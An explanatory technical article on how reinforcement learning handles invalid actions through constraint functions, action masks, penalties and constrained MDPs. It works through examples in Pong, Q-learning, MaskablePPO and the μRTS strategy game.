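# Constraint functions that forbid impossible actions in reinforcement learning

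## What it means to forbid an action in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The program usually picks from a fixed list of actions, some of which may make no sense at a given moment. A paddle that already touches the edge of the screen cannot move any further out, and in any one chess position, most of the moves on a program's list break the rules. A constraint function is a rule that takes the current situation and a proposed action and returns whether the action is valid. Some constraint functions instead return a number for how far the action would break a limit. Designers decide separately what to do with invalid actions, and they have handled them in quite different ways.

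### States, actions, rewards and values

Researchers call the program the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent receives the current state, a description of the situation, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the states, actions and rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

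A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each action a probability in each state, and is now usually a neural network. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, with later rewards normally counting slightly less than immediate ones. The value of a state, V(s), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that.

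The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has a small example that happens to include invalid actions. The agent moves around a grid of 25 cells by stepping north, south, east or west. If it tries to step off the grid, it stays where it is and loses 1 point. When it leaves one special cell in the top row, it earns 10 points and lands in a cell on the bottom edge. Suppose the agent moves at random and each reward loses a tenth of its value for every step of delay. The special cell then has a value of 8.8, less than the 10 points for leaving it, because the agent is likely to bump into the edge soon afterwards. The bottom cell has a value of −1.3. Calculated from the chapter's figures, the Q for stepping south from that cell, into the edge, is about −2.2, while the Q for stepping north is about −0.4.

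Agents learn in two main ways. A value-based agent estimates Q from experience and picks the action with the highest estimate. It improves its estimates using the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A policy-gradient agent adjusts the probabilities in its policy directly, making an action more likely when the rewards that follow are better than expected and less likely when they are worse. Most policy-gradient experiments on invalid actions use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual policy-gradient algorithm, or something close to it.

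Invalid actions can harm both value-based and policy-gradient learning. When a value-based learner searches for the best action in the next state, it may select an impossible one with a mistakenly high estimate, and the error then spreads back to earlier states. A policy-gradient learner wastes attempts on impossible actions.

### From action sets to a separate constraint

The classical theory allows the available actions to differ between states. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) defines a separate set of available actions for each state, often written A(s). Every rule for choosing an action draws only from the current state's set, including rules that choose at random and rules that use the whole history. A state with nothing to decide has a set containing only "do nothing".

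*Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the same approach for a robot that collects empty soda cans. When its battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. When the battery is high, it can only search or wait. The example forbids recharging in that state by leaving it out of the set of available actions, with no separate mechanism.

According to a footnote, the same chapter sometimes assumes one action set for all states to simplify the notation. This assumption is mostly harmless in mathematics, but *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) explains why it stopped being harmless in software. Modern reinforcement learning runs on graphics processors, which are fast because they apply one operation to a whole array of states and actions at once. This works poorly when rows have different lengths, so practitioners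 kept the full array and multiplied it by an action mask, a second array of ones and zeros that cancels the entries for invalid actions.

Neural networks also led designers toward a fixed set of actions. Some early networks took a state and an action as input and returned one Q-value, so the program had to run the network once for every action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a network that takes only the state as input and has one output for each action, so a single run produces all the Q-values. A fixed set of outputs worked well for the paper's video games, which had between 4 and 18 actions, because the list for each game did not change during play.

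*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that has 73 outputs for each of the 64 squares from which a piece might move: 56 for moves along a queen's lines, 8 for knight moves and 9 for pawns that promote to something other than a queen. Only 20 of these 4,672 moves are legal at the start of a game, so more than 99 percent are illegal there. AlphaZero gives illegal moves zero probability and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

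*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) cites the online battle game Dota 2, for which developers merged the actions of all states into one list of 1,837,080 actions. The list includes buying an item, whether or not the player has enough gold.

A network has the same number of outputs in every state, so the information in A(s) has to be supplied separately. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) represents it as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if a check has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The actions with φ(s, a) = 1 form the state-dependent action set. The practical difference is that someone has to write, compute or learn φ, and it can be wrong.

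Krasowski and colleagues allow their function to reject a safe action, but it must never approve an unsafe one. Checking whether an action is valid can also take a lot of computation. Reboul and colleagues give the example of building design, where each action refines the current plan and only a long simulation can show whether the result still meets the requirements. Because nobody can run that simulation for every possible building in advance, they study an agent that learns the mask as it goes. Each time the agent tries an action, it receives an exact score, and the sign of the score determines whether the action was valid.

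### Four kinds of invalid action

An action can be called "invalid" in at least four situations, which are easiest to tell apart by how the environment responds when the agent tries the action.

An impossible action has no effect. For example, an agent that tries to step off the edge of the grid stays put. The usual harm is lost time. *Vejde* (2025), a framework for learning in problems made up of objects and relations, treats invalid actions as equivalent to doing nothing. It masks them because the agent would otherwise waste time exploring combinations that can never work.

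An illegal action breaks a rule, and the environment either rejects it or ends the game. In *VAM* (2026), a study of language models that learn chess, a move outside the allowed list ends the game. Reboul and colleagues model the same outcome with a "cemetery" state. The agent enters this state after any invalid action, never leaves it, and receives no reward there.

An unsafe action is dangerous because the agent can carry it out. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process with a maximum temperature. If the agent keeps heating the process, it will get hotter and enter the unsafe region.

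A useless action is possible and permitted but pointless. For example, the can-collecting robot could drive home to recharge when its battery is full, but the textbook leaves this action out because it "would always be foolish".

Which kind an action belongs to depends more on the environment than on the action itself. Buying an item without enough gold is impossible if the game ignores the attempt, but illegal if the game disqualifies the player for trying. Papers seldom distinguish between the kinds. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) calls an action "irrelevant" if it is physically impossible, forbidden by a specification or evidently counterproductive. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) says that masks exclude actions that are "irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe". The loose wording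 is understandable, since the same code can mask all of these actions.

Masking mistakes have quite different consequences for impossible, unsafe and useless actions. If a mask lets an impossible action through, the agent loses a step, whereas an unsafe action may cause damage. Wrongly forbidding an action also matters, especially when the action is thought useless, because the designer is judging what makes a good strategy and may rule out the best move. Even an impossible action can be useful. In a grid with no "wait" action, for example, the agent can stand still only by walking into a wall.

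### Six ways to treat an invalid action

Once a constraint function (or the environment itself) has identified an invalid action, designers choose among six treatments, sometimes in combination.

- Clamping: the environment accepts an impossible action but lets it have no effect beyond the limit.
- Penalty: the agent receives negative reward for attempting an invalid action, which stays available.
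- Mask: the program gives every invalid action zero probability before the agent chooses.
- Replacement: the program swaps an invalid action for some valid one, such as a random one or a prepared fallback.
- Projection: the program changes an invalid action to the nearest valid one.
- Reject-and-retry: the environment refuses an invalid action and the agent has to choose again.

The grid example combines clamping with a penalty, since a step off the edge leaves the agent in place and also costs a point.

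A mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, so the environment carries out the action the agent chose. Replacement and projection act after the choice and can change the action, so the learning algorithm must handle rewards for actions the agent never picked. Safety filters, which override actions that would make a later failure unavoidable, often act after the choice too. Projection also needs a measure of distance between actions. This is easy to define for the force on a motor, but Krasowski and colleagues point out that there may be no such measure for a list of separate actions. For example, it is hard to say which legal chess move is nearest to an illegal one.

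Unlike the other methods, a penalty does not forbid an action. The agent may still take the action if it has not yet learned to avoid it, or if the reward outweighs the penalty. *VAM* explains that as the penalty grows towards infinity, the best policy gives invalid actions zero probability, which a mask does from the start. Reboul and colleagues regard penalties as a fundamentally flawed way to learn which actions are valid. In their setting, whether an action is allowed is fixed and can be learned from one attempt, while rewards are noisy and take many attempts to estimate. A penalty combines the two in a single noisy signal, so the agent may keep repeating a mistake it could have ruled out permanently. Their argument depends on exact feedback about which actions are allowed. If that feedback came from a faulty sensor, one refusal would be weaker evidence that an action is invalid, and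 the case against penalties would be weaker.

### Every action, or only the average

A mask from a correct constraint function enforces a hard constraint, meaning that the agent never takes an invalid action during or after training. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker notion, the constrained MDP. This is an ordinary MDP that also tracks a cost, for example the number of steps a machine spends above its speed limit. The agent must maximise its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost below a budget d.

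A constrained MDP limits the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still exceed the budget in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 25 per episode, where an episode is one complete run of the task. A policy has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, which is within the budget, even though one episode in ten uses four times the budget. For the industrial process, *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* concludes that a constrained MDP gives only statistical guarantees and does not prohibit individual violations of the temperature limit.

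In practice, even the average cost may exceed the budget. A common method multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight, subtracts it from the reward, and raises the weight whenever the average cost exceeds the budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* notes that with neural networks, this method does not guarantee that the policy will end up within the budget.

Some versions of the constrained MDP are stricter. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) compares a limit on the average violation rate over all scenarios with a limit on the rate in each scenario, and sets both at 0.05. Suppose there are ten equally common scenarios, and a policy never breaks the rules in nine of them but does so half the time in the tenth. Its average violation rate is 0.05, so it satisfies the overall limit, but its rate in the tenth scenario is ten times the limit for that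 scenario. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies the limit to each step, so an agent cannot make up for an excess at one step by being careful at another. This version still allows violations while the agent is exploring.

Designers settle for limiting the average cost mostly because a hard constraint requires knowledge they often lack. To guarantee safety, Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the system, including its uncertainties, and they say that their methods do not apply where no such model exists. A constrained MDP needs only a cost signal, and the agent can learn from experience which actions tend to raise the cost. That may be good enough for a warehouse robot that sometimes goes a little too fast, but it is a poor choice where a single failure is a disaster. Krasowski and colleagues name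 autonomous driving, robots working alongside people and energy grids as areas that call for hard guarantees.

One system can use both a mask and a cost. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, a mask restricts the strike aircraft's choice of corridor and needs no learning. Whether the accompanying suppression flight will stray into closed airspace depends on how the mission unfolds, so the planner has to learn to avoid this from the cost.

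## Pong: a paddle at the edge of the field

Pong is a video game version of table tennis. On the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console, the agent controls the right paddle, the computer controls the left one, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it scores and −1 when its opponent does. Researchers usually run the game in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which uses an emulator of the console to let a program send actions and receive pictures and rewards. The paddle only moves up and down, so the only impossible actions are moving up at the top of the field and moving down at the bottom.

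### Six actions for three movements

Farama Foundation's ALE documentation lists six actions for Pong: do nothing, fire, right, left, right with fire, and left with fire. The paddle moves vertically, but "left" and "right" refer to the original controller, which was a wheel. According to Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, every action with "right" or "left" in its name turns the wheel in that direction, so four of the six actions move the paddle and the other two leave it where it is.

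Published descriptions disagree about how many of Pong's six actions are redundant. Everett, Lütjens and How write in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that four of the six have no effect, which contradicts the specification. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) counts three redundant actions, because "fire" does the same as doing nothing and the two combined actions do the same as plain "left" and "right". That count is correct for movement.

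The fire button may still do something. In the source code of JAXAtari, a re-implementation of Atari games, the ball leaves the paddle faster if the agent presses fire at the moment of contact. If the original game works the same way, deleting the fire actions removes one way to hit the ball harder. *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024) deletes them and trains on three actions, since its version of the game launches the ball automatically.

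Trimming the list of actions can make learning easier. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) switched on all 18 Atari joystick actions in several games and notes that learning gets harder because the agent has to explore the redundant ones too. But trimming can also change a game's difficulty. Pong players could originally turn the wheel by any amount, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that reducing this to left and right steps can make the game easier or harder than its makers intended.

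### What happens at the edge

In ALE, "left" and "right" change the wheel's rotation by a fixed amount, up to a set maximum and minimum, as Nelson (2021) explains in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same behaviour in terms of the agent's actions. When the paddle is at the wall, moving into the wall is equivalent to staying put, and the agent receives no penalty for trying.

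Although the rule is simple, a mask for it is not easy to write in the real game. The mask depends on the wheel's position, which Nelson found was in neither the console's memory nor ALE's public interface, so he had to modify ALE to get it. The paddle also responds to the wheel in a complicated way. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that introduced ALE, reports that fully predicting the paddle requires the agent's last 18 actions, and that the paddle moves only every other frame.

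Even a perfect mask would not keep the paddle from pushing against the edge. By default, ALE repeats the previous action a quarter of the time instead of taking the agent's chosen one, to stop agents from succeeding by memorising one sequence of moves. If the agent has just moved up to the edge and now chooses to stay, the environment will push up again one time in four. The game therefore needs clamping with or without a mask.

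### A paddle with five positions

A smaller model lets us calculate what a mask changes. In this model, the paddle has five positions, numbered 0 (bottom) to 4 (top), and three actions: down, stay and up. The agent picks each available action with equal probability.

With clamping, all three actions are always available, and each has probability 1/3. Let p0 to p4 be the long-run shares of time the paddle spends in each position. The paddle ends a step in position 4 if it was there and stayed, was there and pushed up, or was in position 3 and moved up. So p4 = (2·p4 + p3)/3, which gives p4 = p3. The same reasoning for position 3 gives p3 = (p2 + p3 + p4)/3, and since p4 = p3, p3 = p2. The bottom half mirrors the top, so all five shares equal 1/5. The paddle therefore spends 2/5 of its time at an edge, where one action in three is impossible, so 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15 of its actions, or about 13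 percent, are wasted.

With a mask, the agent at position 4 chooses only between down and stay, with probability 1/2 each. In the long run, the paddle must go from 3 to 4 as often as it goes from 4 to 3. It goes up at a rate of p3 × 1/3 and down at a rate of p4 × 1/2, so p3 is one and a half times p4. Between neighbouring inner positions both rates have the same factor of 1/3, so the three inner shares are equal. The five shares must add up to 1:

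2·p4 + 3 × 1.5·p4 = 6.5·p4 = 1

This gives 2/13 for each edge and 3/13 for each inner position, in proportion to the number of valid actions in each. No action is wasted, and the paddle now spends 31 percent of its time at the edges instead of 40 percent.

So the mask also changes which situations the agent sees while it explores. In Pong this probably helps a little, because the agent gets more practice in the middle of the field. In a game where the important events happen at the edge, the same shift would slow learning.

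The mask helps less as the field grows. With n positions, the random agent with clamping wastes 2/(3n) of its actions, or only 1.3 percent when n is 50. Nearly all the moves in AlphaZero's action space are illegal at the start of a chess game, so a mask matters much less in Pong than in chess, at least for an agent that moves at random. But an agent that has wrongly learned to prefer "up" reaches the top within four steps and wastes every action after that.

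Pong's actions overlap mainly for reasons other than impossible moves. Nelson counted the distinct states reachable from the start of each Atari game, up to the first million, and estimated how many new states each state leads to on average. For Pong the estimate was 1.06, even though the game has six actions. In the middle of the five-position field, for example, "up, down" and "down, up" both return the paddle to where it was. At the top, position 4, they differ because the first "up" does nothing, so "up, down" ends in position 3 and "down, up" ends in position 4. The same exception affects the method in *More Efficient Exploration with Symbolic Priors on Action Sequence Equivalences* (2021), which treats "right, left" and "left, right" as the same in Carnival, another Atari game, although this is true only away from the edges of the screen.

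### Why the mask costs nothing here

A mask takes away options, so it could in principle lower the best score an agent can reach. In the three-action model it does not. At position 4, "up" and "stay" lead to the same next state with the same reward, whatever the ball is doing. They must therefore have the same value:

Q(4, up) = Q(4, stay)

The value of the best action at position 4 is the largest of Q(4, down), Q(4, stay) and Q(4, up). Since Q(4, up) equals Q(4, stay), removing "up" leaves this maximum unchanged. The same holds for "down" at position 0, and the mask removes nothing anywhere else. The Bellman equation uses only these maxima, so it is the same with and without the mask, and so are the best achievable values.

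The argument applies only to the best policy. The mask does change the value of the random policy, because it changes where the paddle spends its time. The two actions also don't have to be equally good, as long as some remaining action is at least as good as the one the mask removes. If the game penalized the agent for pushing into the wall, for example, "up" would be worse than "stay", and removing "up" would still be harmless.

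Something like this happens in JAXAtari, where the paddle has a speed and an acceleration that depends on how long the agent has been pushing. Going by the code, a paddle that has pushed upward for a dozen updates or more leaves the top at 1 pixel per update when the agent reverses, while a paddle that has been resting there leaves at 6. Pushing into the wall is therefore not quite the same as staying there, but it makes the paddle slower to leave, so an agent would rarely be worse off without that action.

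### When pushing into the wall is the best move

The result depends on the "stay" action. Suppose a designer keeps only "up" and "down". With clamping, the agent can still stay at the top by pushing up, as in the grid with no "wait" action. A mask forbids "up" at the top, position 4, so the agent's only valid action there is "down".

Suppose the paddle is at position 4 and covers only the position it is at, and the ball will arrive at position 4 in three steps. With clamping, the agent pushes up three times, stays at 4, and returns the ball. With the mask, every step moves the paddle by exactly one position, so it alternates between even and odd positions. After three steps it can only be at 3 or 1, so it misses the ball and the agent loses the point.

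The mask also causes harm away from the edge. Suppose a paddle at position 3 has to be back there in three steps. With clamping, it can go up to 4, push into the wall for one step, and come back down. With the mask, it cannot do this, because an odd number of steps from position 3 always takes it to an even position. For any given starting position and arrival time, either the even or the odd positions are out of reach with the mask.

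In the real game the damage would usually be smaller. JAXAtari's paddle is 16 pixels tall and its ball is 4 pixels tall, so being one small step off often doesn't matter. Pong also has a "do nothing" action, but designers sometimes remove that action. *More Efficient Exploration with Symbolic Priors on Action Sequence Equivalences* dropped it for Carnival as not useful, though the player could still stand still by firing. Huang and Ontañón give walking into a wall as their example of an invalid action, which is reasonable in most games. Before masking such an action, a designer should check that some other action has the same effect.

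### Q-learning with a mask

Q-learning is the basic value-based algorithm. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards a target, the value that the Bellman equation gives for it. With a mask, the update is

The update rule is Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ], where the maximum is only over actions a′ in A(s′).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, A(s′) is the set of valid actions in s′, α is the learning rate (how far the estimate moves at each update) and γ is the discount factor. The mask limits both which action the agent can take now and which actions count towards the maximum in the target. A programmer can easily apply the first limit and forget the second, since they are in different parts of the code.

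To illustrate this with the five-position paddle, suppose there is no ball and the agent earns 0.1 each time a step ends with the paddle in position 2, the middle. With γ = 0.9, staying in the middle forever is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. The best policy is to go to the middle and stay there.

Now suppose that Q(4, up) happens to start at 2. Starting values are often arbitrary, and normally experience corrects them. But the mask never lets the agent push up at the top, so this estimate stays at 2 for good. If the target uses the maximum over all three actions, the estimate for staying at the top moves towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and so does the estimate for moving up from position 3. The error then spreads downwards. The estimates eventually settle at these values:

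| Position and action | Maximum over valid actions | Maximum over all actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2, stay | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 2, up | 0.90 | 1.62 |
| 3, down | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 3, up | 0.81 | 1.80 |
| 4, down | 0.90 | 1.62 |
| 4, stay | 0.81 | 1.80 |

With the correct target, the agent goes to the middle and stays there. The faulty target makes it leave the middle for the top and stay there, where it earns no reward even though its estimated return is 1.8.

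A half-applied mask is worse than none, because it prevents the agent from trying the invalid action and correcting its estimate. An agent with no mask would overestimate "up" at the top, try it, and receive no reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, each attempt lowers the estimate by 5 percent, so if the other estimates are already correct, "up" falls below "down" after 16 attempts. The usual remedy for a half-applied mask is to set the estimates of invalid actions to a very large negative number before taking the maximum.

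### Masking rewards instead of actions

In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) apply a mask to a value-based agent's reward and leave every action available. They split the reward into components, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each one. To choose an action, the agent multiplies each component's Q-value by that component's weight in the mask and adds up the results. A weight of 1 counts a component in full, a weight of 0 removes it, and a negative weight turns it into a punishment.

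As with the paddle, the next action in the update's target must be the one the agent would choose under the mask, so that the agent's estimates reflect how it will behave.

Keane and colleagues prove that the weighted sum of Q-values converges to the best achievable value with probability one. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and weights, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The result is not surprising, because multiplying the whole update by the weights gives ordinary Q-learning on the weighted reward. They point out that the theorem does not establish anything about components with a weight of 0. This gap is important because they want to train an agent with a component switched off and later give that component a different weight. Their experiments also use neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

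They tested the method on Coup, a card game of bluffing. Each card allows certain actions, but players keep their cards hidden and may claim a card they don't have. A player who is caught loses a card. The reward was 10 for winning, plus 1 each for lying successfully, catching an opponent's lie, and luring an opponent into a false accusation.

One agent trained for a million games on winning and lying, and another on winning and catching lies. In three-player games, the first won 31 percent of the time and the second 43 percent, each against its own pool of opponents. Keane and colleagues write that each agent earned most of its reward from the two components it trained on. But in their table of rewards, the agent trained to catch lies got 9.1 percent of its reward from lying and only 0.8 percent from catching lies. The headings of those two columns may be swapped, in which case the table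 would agree with the text.

The main experiment changed the mask after training. An agent trained only to win played 5,000 games at each of several weights on lying, from −5 to 5. With negative weights, lying fell to nearly zero and the agent won almost as often as before. At a weight of 1, up to 70 percent of its actions were lies, and its win rate fell steadily as the weight rose. The pattern held against a harder mix of opponents, although the agent won less often overall.

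That result is useful for discouraging behaviour without retraining. But strategy masking is closer to a penalty than to an action mask, since the agent can still lie if the other components outweigh the punishment. In Coup, an action mask could prevent all lying, because the program records which cards the agent holds. Strategy masking seems more useful when no such simple test exists, but then someone has to find another way to detect the behaviour and reward it separately during training. Keane and colleagues acknowledge that lying was easy to identify in their game, and say it is unclear how to extend the method to policy-gradient agents.

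### Passing a mask to the software

Most Python code for reinforcement learning connects agents to environments through Gymnasium, a common interface. After each action, the environment returns a new observation, a reward, two signals for whether the episode has ended, and a container for extra information. None of these is reserved for a mask, so a learning algorithm that uses one has to get it separately.

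Gymnasium has a tool called ClipAction that clips an action to within bounds, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.transform_action*. This is useful for a motor that accepts forces between −1 and 1. It would not help with the paddle, because "up" is an ordinary action that becomes impossible only when the paddle is at the top of the field.

Stable-Baselines3 is a widely used library of learning algorithms. Its companion package, SB3-Contrib, includes MaskablePPO, a version of PPO with masking. SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO* explains how to use it. The environment provides a function, action_masks, that returns "true" for each valid action and "false" for each invalid one. For the five-position paddle, the function would return three values: whether the position is above 0, "true" for staying, and whether the position is below 4. If the environment already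 has such a function under another name, the ActionMasker wrapper can connect it. The algorithm fetches the mask automatically during training.

MaskablePPO works with discrete actions, including combinations of several discrete choices, but not with continuous ones such as the angle of a real wheel. It also doesn't support recurrent policies, which carry a memory from one step to the next. This would be a drawback in the original Pong, where the paddle's movement depends on earlier actions. The ActionMasker wrapper fails when several copies of the environment run in separate processes, so the environment itself must then contain the masking function. The package masks only PPO, so anyone who wants masked Q-learning has to make sure they compute the target correctly.

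Outside training, the mask applies only if the program passes it in each time it requests an action. Otherwise, the agent chooses from the full list, including actions it never had to learn to avoid. The library's standard evaluation tools don't apply masks either, so according to SB3-Contrib, users should replace them with special versions. The library's environment checker also tries a random action without checking the mask, so the environment has to handle invalid actions even if the agent will never choose one.

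## μRTS: masking invalid commands in a strategy game

A mask changes little in Pong, which has only two impossible moves, but an untrained agent in a strategy game can pick invalid commands almost all the time. μRTS (pronounced "micro-RTS") is a small real-time strategy game that researchers use because it runs quickly on ordinary computers. Two players share a grid map. Workers harvest resources and carry them to a base, bases produce more workers, and barracks produce soldiers that attack the other side. Both players act at the same time, and a command takes several ticks of game time to finish.

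### Eight choices in one command

In the version of the game that Huang and Ontañón used, a command has eight parts. The first gives the map cell of the unit to act, and the second gives the type of action: do nothing, move, harvest, return, produce or attack. The next four give directions for moving, harvesting, returning and producing. The last two specify what to produce and which cell to attack. The game reads only the parts that fit the action type, so it ignores the attack target in a "move" command.

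By their count, a map with n cells allows 9,216 × n² combinations of a command's eight parts, or about 2.4 million on a 4×4 map and 3 billion on a 24×24 map. A network with 3 billion outputs would be impractical, so the program chooses each part separately, using its own set of logits (raw scores that are converted into probabilities). The network for the largest map then needs only 1,188 outputs.

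Most random commands fail at the first part, which selects a unit. The agent can select any cell on the map, but it usually has only two units it can command, a base and a worker. A random choice picks one of them with probability 2/16 (12.5 percent) on the 4×4 map and 2/576 (0.35 percent) on the 24×24 map. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so on the large map a random agent selects one of its units less than once per episode on average.

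To get any reward, the agent must also choose the worker, the "harvest" action and the right direction. Even if the worker always stood next to exactly one resource, random commands on the 24×24 map would harvest it on average once in 576 × 6 × 4 = 13,824 attempts. A mask that limits the choice to the two units raises this to once in 48.

### The masked softmax

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If l(a) is the logit of action a, then

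π(a | s) = exp(l(a)) / Σ exp(l(b)), where the sum is over all actions b.

To mask an action, the program replaces its logit with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the softmax. The exponential of that number is so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero. The masked policy π′ is therefore

π′(a | s) = exp(l(a)) / Σ exp(l(b)) for valid actions, where the sum is over valid actions only, and π′(a | s) = 0 for invalid ones.

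*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this gives the same result as computing the probabilities, setting the invalid ones to zero and rescaling the rest, as AlphaZero does. Both methods need at least one valid action. A unit with obstacles on all sides may have none, so the paper recommends adding a "do nothing" action that is always valid. If no action were valid, all the logits would equal the same large negative number, and the softmax would give every invalid action the same probability without raising an error.

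Huang and Ontañón illustrate the effect on learning with four actions that all have a logit of 1 and all earn a reward of 1. After choosing an action, a policy-gradient learner changes the logits in proportion to the gradient of the log-probability of that action, multiplied by the reward. For a softmax, the gradient is 1 − π(a) for the chosen action and −π(b) for every other action b. Suppose the agent chooses action 1, and action 3 is invalid:

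| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the mask, the gradient for the invalid action's logit is zero, so this update does not directly change that logit. In a real network, the logit can still change because all the outputs share weights.

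### Why the masked update is valid

The mask comes from outside the network, so it is not obvious that the usual theory still applies. Huang and Ontañón supplied the missing argument in a 2020 preprint, which they published in the proceedings of the FLAIRS conference in 2022. It rests on the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = E[ Σ ∇ log π(a | s) · G ]

Here J is the expected total reward, G is the reward the agent collects from a given step onwards, and the sum is over the steps of an episode. The theorem requires the agent to choose its actions using π, and π to be differentiable, meaning its probabilities change smoothly with the network's parameters.

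In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy π′ is too. Since the agent also chooses its actions from π′, the theorem applies to π′.

The argument holds only if the set of valid actions depends only on the state, not on the network's parameters. A rule such as "drop every action with a probability below 1 percent" would break this condition, because a tiny change in the parameters could push an action across the threshold and make the probabilities jump.

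The proposition shows that the update is a correct gradient for the masked policy. Reboul and colleagues cite it as showing that masking preserves the convergence of policy-gradient learning, which is a stronger claim. The proposition also doesn't show that the network learns which actions are invalid.

### Masks and penalties on four maps

Huang and Ontañón then trained agents with PPO on a simplified task in which the opponent's units stood still. The agent earned 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for returning it to the base. They used four map sizes, trained each agent for 500,000 steps, and repeated every run with four random seeds. Their mask covered only the acting unit and the attack target, so an agent could still choose, for example, an impossible direction.

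They compared proper masking with penalties of 0, −0.01, −0.1 and −1 for each invalid action. They also tried "naive" masking, which uses the mask to choose actions but calculates the update from the unmasked probabilities. Finally, they took agents trained with the proper mask and tested them without it. The table gives the average reward per episode.

| Map | Mask | Naive mask | Best penalty | Mask removed after training |
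|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.00 | 59.61 | 40.00 | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 25.93 |
| 16×16 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 1.00 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 40.00 | 38.50 | 0.50 | 17.37 |

On every map, the agents with the proper mask found their first reward within about 400 steps. They reached an average of 40 points after 9 percent of the training time on the smallest map and 18 percent on the largest. The paper overstates the result by describing these times as very similar, but a doubling is small when the number of cells grows 36-fold.

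Penalties worked only on the 4×4 map, and only at the right size. A penalty of −0.01 led to 40 points there, while a penalty of −1 led to none. On the larger maps, most agents with a negative penalty learned to avoid cells without a usable unit but hardly ever harvested anything. Huang and Ontañón suggest that a large penalty discourages exploration. With a penalty of 0 on the largest map, the agent chose an invalid unit in 198 of 200 steps, about as often as a random agent. Penalties can also make an action less likely in unvisited states where it is valid, according to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026).

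The penalties failed partly because the agents had too little training time. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* repeated the experiment with 1 million steps, and agents with a penalty of −0.01 scored more than 30 points on the 10×10 map as well as the 4×4 one. They still did badly on the two larger maps.

Agents trained with a mask lost more than half their reward on the two larger maps when they played without it. On the 24×24 map, they chose an invalid unit in 150 of 200 steps but still did far better than agents trained with penalties.

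### Choosing with the mask, updating without it

Naive masking is the policy-gradient counterpart of the half-applied mask in Q-learning. In the four-action example, the agent chooses each valid action a third of the time, so the average naive update is +0.083 for each valid action and −0.25 for the invalid one. The average proper update is zero, as it should be when all valid actions are equally good.

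So naive masking makes the invalid action less likely even though the agent never tried it. If the reward were −1 instead of 1, all the signs would flip and the invalid action would become more likely. Both signs occur during training because PPO multiplies each update by the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action turned out than expected.

In the harvesting task, naive masking did surprisingly well. On the 4×4 map, the agent learned to cross to the other side and harvest more resources there. But on the 24×24 map, naive masking needed 49 percent of the training time to reach 40 points, compared with 18 percent for the proper mask. The policy also changed much more between updates than under any other method, which is a bad sign because PPO is designed to keep these changes small.

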